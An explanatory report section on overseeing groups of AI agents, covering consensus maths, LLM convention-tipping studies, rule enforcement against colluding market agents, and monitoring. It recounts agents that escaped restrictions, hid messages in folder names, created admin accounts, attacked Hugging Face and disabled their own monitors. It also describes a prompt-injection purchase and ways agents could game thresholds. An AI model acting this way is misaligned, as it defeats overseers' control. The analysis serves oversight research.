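| Chain, 3 followers | 0.198 | 23 | Yes |
| Chain, 10 followers | 0.022 | 206 | Yes |
| Star, any number of followers | 1 | 4.6 | No, if there are two or more |
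| Full mesh, any number of followers | 1 | 4.6 | No, if there are two or more |

The star is fast at any size, but its leader cannot treat followers differently. Suppose that follower A starts at 4 and follower B at 10, and that the leader can change its own number, u, whenever it likes. Each follower hears only the leader:

ẋ_A = u − x_A

ẋ_B = u − x_B

Subtracting one line from the other gives the rate at which the difference between A and B changes:

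ẋ_A − ẋ_B = −(x_A − x_B)

The difference between the followers doesn't depend on the leader's number, so the leader can raise or lower both followers but can't move them apart. The difference starts at 6 and shrinks to 2.2 after one unit of time and to 0.04 after five.

The cause is symmetry. If A and B swapped places, the network would look the same from the leader's position, so the leader's signals push both equally. A ring with one leader has the same problem, because each follower on the left has a mirror image on the right. Rahmani and colleagues prove that a single leader cannot fully steer a network with this kind of symmetry. They also construct a network without this symmetry that a single leader still can't fully steer.

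Tanner's earlier result, from 2004, covers every case. It uses eigenvectors, which here are patterns of disagreement that shrink without changing shape. The leader has full control only if its signal affects every such pattern. In the star, the signal does not affect the pattern "A above B".

A chain led from one end has no symmetry, because each follower is at a different distance from the leader. By varying its number over time, the leader can in theory bring the followers to any set of values in any amount of time, however short. But it would have to know the exact network, and its number might have to swing to extreme values. It also could not keep the followers at different values, because the only lasting state under one leader is agreement.

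Rahmani and colleagues note that a well-connected leader brings agreement faster but makes symmetry more likely. In a full mesh, people could steer each agent separately only if all but one of the agents were leaders. A shared board that every agent reads is much like a full mesh, so it is better suited to a correction that applies to all agents, such as sending fewer requests, than to one that should change only some agents' behaviour.

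### When the stubborn agent is hostile

The consensus rule works the same way no matter who fixed the leader's number. An attacker who takes over one agent and holds its number at 12 can draw the whole group to 12, just as a person could draw it to 2.

If a person and an attacker both try to steer the group, each through an agent with a fixed value, the group never agrees. With the person's agent fixed at 2 and the attacker's at 12, three followers in a chain between them would settle at 4.5, 7 and 9.5. Adding agents loyal to the person only partly offsets the attacker's influence. If every follower heard from three agents fixed at 2 and one fixed at 12, they would all settle at 4.5.

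Computer scientists have a stricter way to deal with faulty or hostile participants. Around 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to reach agreement when f of them may be faulty, which includes telling different participants different things. Reaching agreement under these conditions became known as the Byzantine generals problem.

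Three agents are too few to cope with one that is faulty. Suppose A tells B to wait, but C tells B that A's order was to release the repair. B can't tell whether C is lying or A gave two different orders. Since A may be honest, B has to obey A and wait. But if A did give two orders, C is in the same position with the orders reversed, so C obeys A too and releases the repair while B waits.

Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A ordered, and each follows the majority of the three orders it has heard. If A is honest and one of the others lies, the honest agents still hear two true orders and one false one. If A is faulty, the other three exchange honest reports and reach the same majority.

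By this bound, a group of 1,200 agents could withstand up to 399 faulty ones, but a flaw shared by copies of one model could make far more than a third of the group faulty at once. Digital signatures can relax the bound by preventing agents from misreporting one another's messages. Neither method checks whether an order is wise, so if A is honest but mistaken, the others will agree on its mistaken order.

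Engineers have also adapted the averaging rule to cope with hostile agents. In resilient consensus, each agent ignores the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest. Suppose an agent's neighbours are at 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, and a person has fixed a sixth neighbour at 2. If the agent drops the highest and lowest values, it discards the person's correction and moves towards 10.5. The median step in the Ripple Effect Protocol could discard a correction in the same way.

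The filter cannot distinguish a correction from an attack, because both look like outliers. People could get past it by controlling more of each agent's neighbours than the filter discards, but so could an attacker. People could also have the agents exempt any value that carries an authorised person's signature from the filter, but an attacker who stole that person's key could then use the same exemption.

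### Conventions that nobody chose

Language-model agents adapt to one another, though they rarely settle anything by averaging numbers. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Two agents, paired at random, each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five games, but it isn't told it belongs to a larger group and gets no reward for agreement across the group.

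In groups of 24 agents, one letter became dominant with all four models tested, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. Groups favoured some letters over others even when individual agents had no preference. A Llama 3.1 70B agent choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is consistent with chance. By its third game, it picked M 56.3% of the time because it responded differently to failures with Q than to failures with M. Groups then tended to settle on M. Testing one agent's first choice would not have shown which letter the group would favour or which corrections it would resist.

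To see how firmly a group held its convention, the researchers added a "committed minority" of agents that always used the other letter. If the minority was large enough, everyone else switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48, while the 67% was 16 agents in a group of 24, which is a majority. In a similar experiment with people in 2018, the threshold was about 25%. With Llama 3.1, some groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

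Under the averaging rule, one stubborn agent always wins in the end. A person who corrects a group of language-model agents through a single agent, though, may have no lasting effect if the threshold is more than one agent. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the threshold also depends on direction. For one model, it was 3% for a switch between two conventions and over 63% for the reverse.

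### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

The social scientists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models' training data may have included descriptions of the naming game, and that the models may be reproducing its known result. They also argued that agreement is trivial if agents stick with a word that has worked.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that every model questioned answered as if it were playing against one partner, whereas most research on the naming game involves large groups. If agents stuck with their first success, different pairs would keep using different words and the group would never agree. The reply also argues that a minority could not overturn the convention if models were following a memorised script. That argument is weaker,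 since the models' training data could have covered tipping points too. The groups that switched letters without a committed minority are harder to explain as a memory of human experiments.

For oversight, whether the behaviour is reliable matters more than where it came from. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 mostly small open models in groups of 24 agents. Groups running ten of the models formed conventions. Much of the agreement seems to have come from agents preferring the same names before they interacted. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time, but they took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

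Small changes in how information is presented to the agents could also matter a lot. Groups running on Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described each agent's persona, but in none when a table gave the same information.

Bin Tareaf estimated tipping thresholds for seven models, and none was within the 21% to 25% range seen in people. However, all seven estimates were multiples of 10%, so the test may have been too coarse to find a threshold in that range. With two other models, even a committed minority of 40% failed to overturn the convention. An overseer can't safely assume that a minority large enough to overturn a convention with one model will be large enough with another.

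### Position matters more than numbers

In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents can deal only with their neighbours. The researchers simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Using live models would have been very expensive, so they used records of how likely each of four models was to choose one of two words after any sequence of five games.

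As in the chain, sparse links made agreement slower, by up to 12 times. But they sometimes made agreement possible. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never settled on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet everyone, but always did when each agent kept the same four neighbours. The agreement disappeared when the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours, so it evidently depended on lasting local ties.

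To measure tipping, Passaro and colleagues used networks of 10,000 agents, including one with a few highly connected hubs. They placed the committed agents in three kinds of position:

| Where the committed agents were | Median share needed | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 2.6% | 260 |
| In random places | 16% | 1,600 |
| At the least connected points | 34.9% | 3,490 |

A few well-placed people, including attackers, could therefore have far more influence than many people at the edges of the network. An organisation that wants to be able to correct its agents should know which of them are hubs and guard those most closely.

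For most models, groups with limited links were also easier to tip than groups in which everyone could meet. With Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn the group's preferred word fell from 29% to 13% when each agent had only four neighbours. With Llama 3.1, the share rose from 24% to 31%. The agents had only two words to choose from and remembered only five games, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to agents doing real work.

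Group size may also matter. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compares groups of 20 to 500 agents and finds that in larger groups the majority's influence stays about the same or grows slightly, while the agents' own bias tends to weaken. This could make it harder for a few agents with the right answer to resist a large group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that outcomes become predictable above a critical size, which could help an overseer who has studied the model beforehand.

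### When to leave a swarm alone

Research on human–swarm interaction studies how people direct large groups of simple robots. In a 2016 survey of the field, Andreas Kolling and colleagues describe four main ways to control a swarm: switch its behaviour, change the settings of its rules, place signals in its environment, or guide a few selected robots as leaders. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army journal article, cites work by Walker and colleagues in which people guide selected leaders so that robots acting on local information still pursue one goal.

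Timing matters too. A swarm sometimes does better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after a command, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". Suppose robots can receive signals only from others nearby, and an operator tells them to gather and then to move east. The swarm will split if the order to move comes before the stragglers are within range, but a short wait would keep it together.

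In the chain of ten followers, the last follower hardly moves for some time after the leader changes its number. An operator who watched only that follower might think the correction had failed and send a stronger one. Both corrections would then travel down the chain, and the group could overshoot.

A human overseer of AI agents may face the same problem when a correction takes time to spread across a board. But if the agents are doing harm, waiting lets it continue, and the overseer may not know how long a group of language-model agents needs to settle. Engineers can calculate this for a chain because they know the rule each follower obeys.

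### Where the mathematics stops

Consensus equations describe agents whose positions are numbers and who always move towards their neighbours' positions. But many decisions are between options with no midpoint, as would have been the case if half the July agents had wanted to attack Hugging Face and half had not.

Rahmani and colleagues also assume that the network stays fixed. The July agents set up new mailboxes and joined new projects as they went, so a map of their links would soon have been outdated. An agent that rejected a correction could look for others that had not received it.

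Even an agent that accepts a correction has to interpret it. If a person tells a group to put less load on the supplier's website, one agent may send fewer requests, while another may send the same number through a different account. A follower in the equations can't choose how to interpret a correction, and it can't agree to do something and then put it off for two hours, as one July agent did when others wanted it to sacrifice its run.

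Agents that understand language can also be easier to steer. The leader of a star sends the same number to every follower, so it can't move A and B apart. A person who writes to language-model agents can address A and B by name and tell them to do different things. A message on a board can also reach everyone there at once, without passing from neighbour to neighbour.

Someone trying to steer a group can also give reasons. The committed agents in the naming game could only repeat a word, so those experiments do not show how many agents it would take to change a group's course by argument. A person with a good explanation, or an attacker with a persuasive false one, might need far fewer agents than the thresholds suggest.

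## Can oversight be built into the rules by which agents interact?

A person who steers a group through a few of its members has to find the right ones and hope the correction spreads. Another approach is to set rules for how agents interact, which apply whatever each agent decides. A town manages traffic this way, setting the rules at junctions and leaving people to plan their own journeys.

### Traffic laws for robots

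Suppose a warehouse has many robots, programmed by different people. One person could plan all their movements, but would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate or call a central controller whenever they were about to collide, but this might keep them talking constantly or overload the controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, propose an approach between these two, in which the robots follow social laws, restrictions that each robot obeys and can rely on the others to obey. For example, if every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

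Shoham and Tennenholtz compare several laws for robots moving on a square grid. Under the simplest, all the robots keep moving along one winding loop that visits every position. They never collide, but on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot has to make 9,999 moves to reach the position just behind it.

A more flexible law requires robots that can sense their neighbours. One-way streets cross the grid, the first robot to reach a junction goes first, and stricter rules apply inside the blocks between the streets. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey that would take t units of time on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. A 100-unit journey on the same grid would therefore take up to about 300 units. The robots still choose their own destinations and plan their own routes.

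Such a law makes oversight easier because a person can check it once instead of checking every move. Shoham and Tennenholtz could rule out collisions without knowing where any robot was going. But the guarantee holds only if every robot obeys, and Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when different people design the agents, following some laws may be irrational for them. For example, a robot might reach its destination sooner by driving on the left.

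### Software that admits only permitted moves

In the early 2000s, Marc Esteva and other researchers in Spain built software that enforces rules on agents without relying on them to obey. The software, called an electronic institution, sits between the agents and lets through only the messages that its rules allow at that point in the interaction. Sierra et al. describe the institution as both specifying which interactions are legitimate and ensuring that agents keep to them. A designer uses a tool called Islander to define the agents' roles, a shared vocabulary and a set of scenes, each with its own pattern of permitted messages. Another program, Ameli, then runs the institution.

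Suppose the online shop and its software supplier deal with each other through an electronic institution. In the delivery scene, the supplier's agent submits a repair, and the shop's agent tests it and either accepts or disputes it. If the supplier's agent tries to declare the job complete before the shop has accepted the repair, the institution's software blocks the message, whereas A2A would let it through.

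This rule works regardless of how the supplier's agent reasons, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal anything about its model. But the software can block only what it can recognise. If a hospital forbids its agents to discriminate by age when they allocate organs, the software can't enforce the ban by blocking one type of message, because no message will be labelled as discrimination. Someone would have to examine who received the organs and why.

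Researchers distinguish regimentation, which makes it impossible to break a rule (as a locked gate does), from enforcement, which detects and punishes violations (as a speed camera does). In Carlini's compiler team, the version-control software regimented task claims by preventing two agents from holding the same task. The July agents' HOLD notices were neither regimented nor enforced.

Regimentation is better for acts that software can recognise and nobody can undo. Enforcement suits breaches that show up only over time or depend on context, but it needs a penalty the agent has a reason to avoid.

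### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforcement works on language-model agents. In its simulated market, two agents each run a company that can make the same two products. Every round, they choose how much of each to make, and a product's price falls as its total supply rises. The agents can't send each other messages. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that agents in this kind of market tend to divide it between them, each taking over one product.

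In the market Lin and colleagues set up, companies have an incentive to divide the products between them. The price of each product is $100 minus half the total quantity, and each company can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. In theory, if the companies compete, each product sells for about $63 and each company earns about $1,444 a round. If each company is the only seller of the product it makes more cheaply, the price customers pay rises to $70 and each company earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more.

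Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- With no rules, the agents simply tried to make a profit.
- With a written ban, their instructions also prohibited collusion and dividing the market, but nothing happened if they did it anyway.
- With enforced rules, a program looked for suspicious patterns in quantities and market shares. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Companies that returned to competing could earn credits to reduce their fines.

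A public document listed every penalty and every way back to good standing, and the program could do only what the document allowed. The program recorded each step in a permanent log. Each round, both agents received a notice about their status and how to improve it.

For penalties to deter a company, the expected loss has to be at least as large as the gain:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the institution detects and punishes the breach, S is the size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit. In the example, a 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so it deters a company only if the chance of punishment is at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

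The researchers rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far each company specialised and how concentrated the market for each product was:

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs. Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations. The written ban had mixed effects. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both agents ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

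The threat of punishment didn't make the agents obey from the start. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because agents under enforced rules received regular feedback on their behaviour and agents under the written ban did not. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would show how much the feedback achieved by itself.

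A more serious weakness is that the researchers measured the program's success using the same patterns it looked for, specialisation and concentration. An agent that learned to avoid those patterns would get a good rating even if customers still paid too much. Profits fell 16% compared with no rules, which suggests that collusion did become less rewarding, though the fines themselves may account for some of the fall. The study tested only two companies at a time, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

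### A controlled market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose a much more extensive set of rules, partly in case general intelligence emerges from a network of narrower agents. Their agents would trade inside a market connected to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure only through monitored gateways. People would check payments, code and messages before these took effect outside. They acknowledge that the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but that every opening is also a possible route for harm. Agents could also produce more requests than people can check.

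An agent would need a cryptographic identity in a central directory, linked to its owner's verified legal identity, before it could trade. Any agents it created would need the same. Each agent would also register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and records it could use. An agent that runs code might have to go through a slow, closely monitored gateway to reach one that handles data.

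An agent's reputation would depend on its past conduct. The market would have to stop owners from inflating their agents' reputations with fake identities. For high-stakes work, an agent would pay a deposit into escrow, to be held by a third party until the job was done. The agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

Fees could discourage less serious harm. If an agent fills a shared database with near-duplicates, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market could charge more for an entry that is 95% redundant than for one that adds something new. Without such incentives, careful agents may lose business to careless ones, because safety checks take time and money.

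Circuit breakers would slow or pause trading when something abnormal happened, such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group taking over much of the computing power. The market might first raise fees or limit requests in the affected area, and pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. The rapid growth of the July agents' board could have tripped a circuit breaker, but only if somebody had been counting messages in a store meant for software.

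The market would keep an audit log in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, which would reveal any later tampering. Investigators could use the log to trace harm back through a chain of agents.

Tomašev and colleagues say that many of these measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Most have simpler relatives that people already use or have tested:

| Measure | What already exists | What the proposal adds |
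|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signed A2A agent cards and accounts on individual services | A directory that links every agent in the market to a legal owner |
| Permissions | Limits on the tools and data a program can use | Registered roles across a whole market |
| Reputation | Ratings of people and businesses on separate websites | Ratings that decide what an agent may do |
| Deposits | Escrow services and self-executing contracts | Deposits that agents lose if an AI overseer finds them at fault |
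| Circuit breakers | Trading halts on stock exchanges | Automatic limits on groups of agents |
| Audits | Tamper-evident logs | A full record of agents' transactions and decisions |

The simulated market tested only a small part of this, mainly automatic detection, fines and suspensions. It does not show that the measures would work together, or that they would work with thousands of agents.

### A disputed sale between two agents

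*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tools for agents that deal with one another across the open internet. The paper defines "agent infrastructure" as technical systems outside the agents that shape what agents do and help correct mistakes. It compares training an agent to teaching someone to drive, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and emergency lanes.

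Suppose the online shop lets its agent spend up to $2,000 on a tax repair. The supplier's agent sends a description of the repair that contains hidden text instructing any agent reading it to buy a $12,000 support plan. The shop's agent buys the plan. The shop wants its money back, but the supplier insists that the order was valid.

Both companies first need to know who they are dealing with. Identity binding links an agent, or its actions, to a person or company. The names needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold them and release them only for a purpose such as legal action. Here, the records would link the order to the shop and the description to the supplier.

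A certificate could then show what the shop's agent had authority to do. If it stated that a person must approve any purchase over $2,000, and the supplier's agent could read it before accepting the order, the shop would have a strong case. But a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

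The companies could also have agreed in advance to put the payment in escrow and cancel the sale if an independent reviewer found that one agent had hijacked the other. The shop would file an incident report containing both agents' identifiers and their messages, and the reviewer would search the messages for the hidden text. Such a system would need to filter out false reports, which agents could produce in large numbers.

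If the reviewer sided with the shop, the escrow service would return the money and the supplier would cancel the plan. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and researchers have built software that can restore a language-model system to an earlier saved state. But some actions can't be reversed. If the shop's agent had also sent customers' addresses to the supplier, nobody could be sure that every copy was gone.

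The supplier might reply that a hacker had planted the text. Investigators could use the records to trace the text, but not to decide whether the supplier should pay for failing to protect its documents or the shop should pay for using an agent that was easy to trick. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identity binding does not settle who is liable. They also warn that easy reversals could make owners less careful, and suggest insurance in which the owner bears part of the cost.

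A bank that refused any payment from the agent above $2,000 would have prevented the sale. Where a simple limit like this is possible, it seems much better than relying on certificates, reviewers and refunds.

### How agents could get round the rules

Agents may learn to satisfy the letter of a rule. In the simulated market, one condition for relief from fines was that a measure of market concentration had to be 0.65 or lower. The measure adds the squares of the companies' market shares, so a company with 77% of a product's sales could meet the condition:

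0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

With the costs in the earlier example, competition would give the leading company a share of only about 64%, so the company could keep a much larger share and still pass this check.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. This makes gaming harder, but public rules let agents know how to comply and let outsiders check that the penalties are fair. An institution could publish its rules and penalties while keeping some of its tests secret. Even this might backfire, since the July agents tried to fool a scorer they only imagined.

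Agents can also communicate outside the channel the rules cover, as the July agents did when they turned folder names into messages. Chan and colleagues suggest making official channels faster and less restricted than the alternatives, so that agents have a reason to use them, but this would not deter agents with something to hide from communicating elsewhere.

A stronger reply is to control what takes effect instead of what agents say. If payments can go only through the governed market, a secret deal made elsewhere still has to pass the market's checks. The agents in the simulated market colluded without exchanging messages, so blocking their communication would not have stopped them, but the program could detect the pattern in their sales. This protection fails if agents find another way to act, as they did in July with Hugging Face's exposed credentials.

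### Who controls the institution?

Agents could also gain influence over whoever makes or applies the rules. The July agents gained administrator access to the store they used for messages, and the agents at Socket wrote most of the changes to the checks on their own work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or groups of agents could take over a market's enforcement system and disable it or use it against others.

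*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a separation of powers as a safeguard. One independent body would write the rules, another would carry out the work, and a third would judge the results before release. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a blockchain foundation with its own digital token to promote. Its main case study describes how the design would work but does not test it. The separation would offer little protection if all three bodies relied on copies of the same model.

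Bad rules can be hard to replace even if nobody has captured the institution. The system that directs internet traffic lets any network claim to offer a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally cut it off worldwide. A safer version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Chan and colleagues worry that agents' protocols could become just as hard to replace, because a company that switches early loses contact with those that haven't switched.

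Whoever runs the institution can fine agents, suspend them or revoke their identities, and so may seem like a commander. Whether they are one depends on how much choice the rules leave the agents. The law that keeps robots on a winding loop dictates every move as completely as a commander could, while the one-way streets leave each robot free to choose where to go.

An operator that can rewrite the rules at short notice for a single agent is in effect that agent's commander. One that has to publish general rules and can impose only the penalties they list has much less power, because it doesn't set goals or assign tasks. These limits protect agents' owners from abuse, but they also give the operator no authority to act when agents cause harm that no rule anticipated. Someone else would then have to notice the harm and be able to stop it.

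## Who watches the group, and how can it be stopped?

OpenAI owned the July agents, the package store they used as a board, and the computers they ran on, so it needed nobody else's permission to stop them. Even so, 22 days passed between a security alert on 27 June and the start of the shutdown on 19 July.

### From the first alert to the shutdown

| Date | What happened | What failed | What was probably missing |
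|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run | Understanding and stopping | Knowledge of how serious it was, and perhaps clear authority |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy traffic crashed the store, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions | Understanding | Knowledge among the leaders in charge |
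| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | Redirection | The same knowledge |
| 8 July | Agents started a new board | Observation | Technical means |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the runs and begin containment | Stopping, which was slow | Technical means |

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages through the store and using it to reach other systems. It is unclear why they let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The company has since promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or end a run, which suggests that the on-call staff may not have known whether the decision was theirs.

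After the crash, OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. These steps fixed the software but did not change the agents' habit of looking for one another. Incident-response leaders did not realise that there was a message board or why it mattered, although on-call staff had traced one eight days earlier and another team had seen signs of one in May. A chain of command should pass such reports to the people who make decisions, but here it apparently didn't. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs.

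OpenAI took 11 days to notice the new board. It acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during these evaluations. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, before OpenAI knew they had attacked anyone.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own research systems. Early the next day, staff disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

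### Reviewers that pass cases upwards

People can't read everything that 1,200 agents write while the agents are still working. AI reviewers can do most of the reading and pass worrying cases to people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a system of this kind on medical questions. It copies the way a nurse refers a patient to a doctor, and a doctor to a specialist:

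1. One agent chooses the expertise that the case needs, and another assigns the chosen reviewers to three tiers.
2. Each reviewer rates the risk from low to critical, states its confidence, explains its reasoning and says whether to pass the case up.
3. If any reviewer in a tier asks for it, or the tier as a whole agrees, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with comments.
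4. A final agent reads all the opinions and gives a verdict.

The system can also ask for a human. It often did this when its reviewers were very confident that the risk was high. A rule to call a human only when the AI was unsure would have missed those cases.

These are the results on four tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test | One model alone | Best other method | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|
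| Responding appropriately to difficult medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Choosing whom to treat first, given an ethical priority | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| Answering multiple-choice questions about health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Resisting harmful requests that include images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

The tiered system also narrowly came first on a fifth test, which covered unethical requests. Its leads in the last two rows of the table are smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence for an improvement comes mainly from the first two rows.

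Removing the three reviewers in the first tier did more damage than removing either of the higher tiers. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense because a dangerous case that the first tier clears never reaches the specialists.

Still, in a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60% in deciding whom to treat first. The reviewers in these tests had an easier job than an overseer of working agents, because they judged one case at a time and nothing happened while they deliberated.

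### How OpenAI now monitors its agents

On 29 October, OpenAI described a layered system for monitoring its own agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer looks for worrying patterns in a model's activations. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, another AI agent can investigate the monitored agent's history. For sensitive work, a further check compares the transcript with network records before the system alerts a person.

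The first layer may not recognise new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that this layer clears. (Training runs for the most advanced models skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewer.) If the first layer misses a certain behaviour every time, the chance that the sample includes at least one of k separate cases is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If each case has a 5% chance of being checked at random, the chance of checking at least one is 5% for a single case, 51% for 14 and 95% for 60. Random checks are therefore good at finding a habit that spreads through a group, but poor at finding one agent that does something harmful once.

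The reviewers rely heavily on agents' written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to this reasoning do better than monitors given only the agents' actions. But most of the models it compared were not perfectly monitorable, and changes in training could make them harder to monitor.

Reviewing agents separately could also miss harm that arises only from their combined actions. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to alert staff, which would partly address this.

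OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity with the new monitors running. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what the agents had done.

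An earlier alert might not have been enough, because the alert of 27 June reached people and they let the run continue. A new rule may matter more than the monitors. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, whereas in June a run continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. The company is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

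Monitors like these find harmful actions after agents have taken them. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also has an "auto-review" mode. Before the agent takes an action that needs extra permission, a second model checks it and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. The company has not reported how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

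False alarms matter because people have to deal with them. If 1,200 agents take 9,600 actions a day that need review, a reviewer that wrongly refers 1% of them to a person creates 96 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is twice as many as one person can handle.

Agents also must not be able to alter the systems that monitor them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two cases in October in which agents weakened their own monitoring during coding jobs. OpenAI could not say whether the agents were trying to avoid oversight or had followed their instructions too eagerly.

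### What a third reviewer is worth

Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same fault is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that each reviewer still misses 10%, but that all three fail together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, they fail independently at a rate r, which has to bring each reviewer's total to 10%:

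0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10, so r ≈ 0.053

The chance that all three miss a fault is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

Out of 1,000 faults, about 50 get past all the reviewers instead of one. Adding reviewers barely helps:

| Number of reviewers | Faults that all miss if mistakes are independent | Faults that all miss if all reviewers fail together in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
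| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5% |

Reducing the shared failures from 5% to 2.5% would help more than adding seven reviewers. But a company that tests each reviewer separately would not discover the shared failures, because each reviewer misses 10% of faults whether or not the failures are shared. It would have to test all the reviewers on the same faults and count how often they miss the same ones.

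Reviewers that run on the same model are especially likely to fail together, because they learned from the same data and rewards. If one copy mistakes a disguised attack for routine maintenance, the others probably will too.

A reviewer that shares a model with the agents it watches may also be too sympathetic to them. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about the July agents working together against the rules could even make their AI analysts more inclined to do the same.

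Models from different companies should have fewer blind spots in common, though they often make the same mistakes. Reviewers can also miss the same problem because they all read the same incomplete log. So it helps to include other kinds of checks, such as network records, automated tests and people who look at the original evidence. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from ordinary security monitoring, which did not depend on a language model understanding what the agents were doing.

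### Stopping a group that takes no orders

A commander can tell everyone below to stop. In a group of peers, no agent's order to halt binds the rest, so people have to take away something that the agents need:

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the agents' processes | The agents' own work | Programs they left running, and timers that start new agents |
| Revoke credentials | Access to accounts and data | The agents, and any access that doesn't need those credentials |
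| Isolate the shared store | Messages and shared records | Agents working alone or through another channel |
| Withdraw computing power | Everything on those machines | Programs on machines that belong to someone else |

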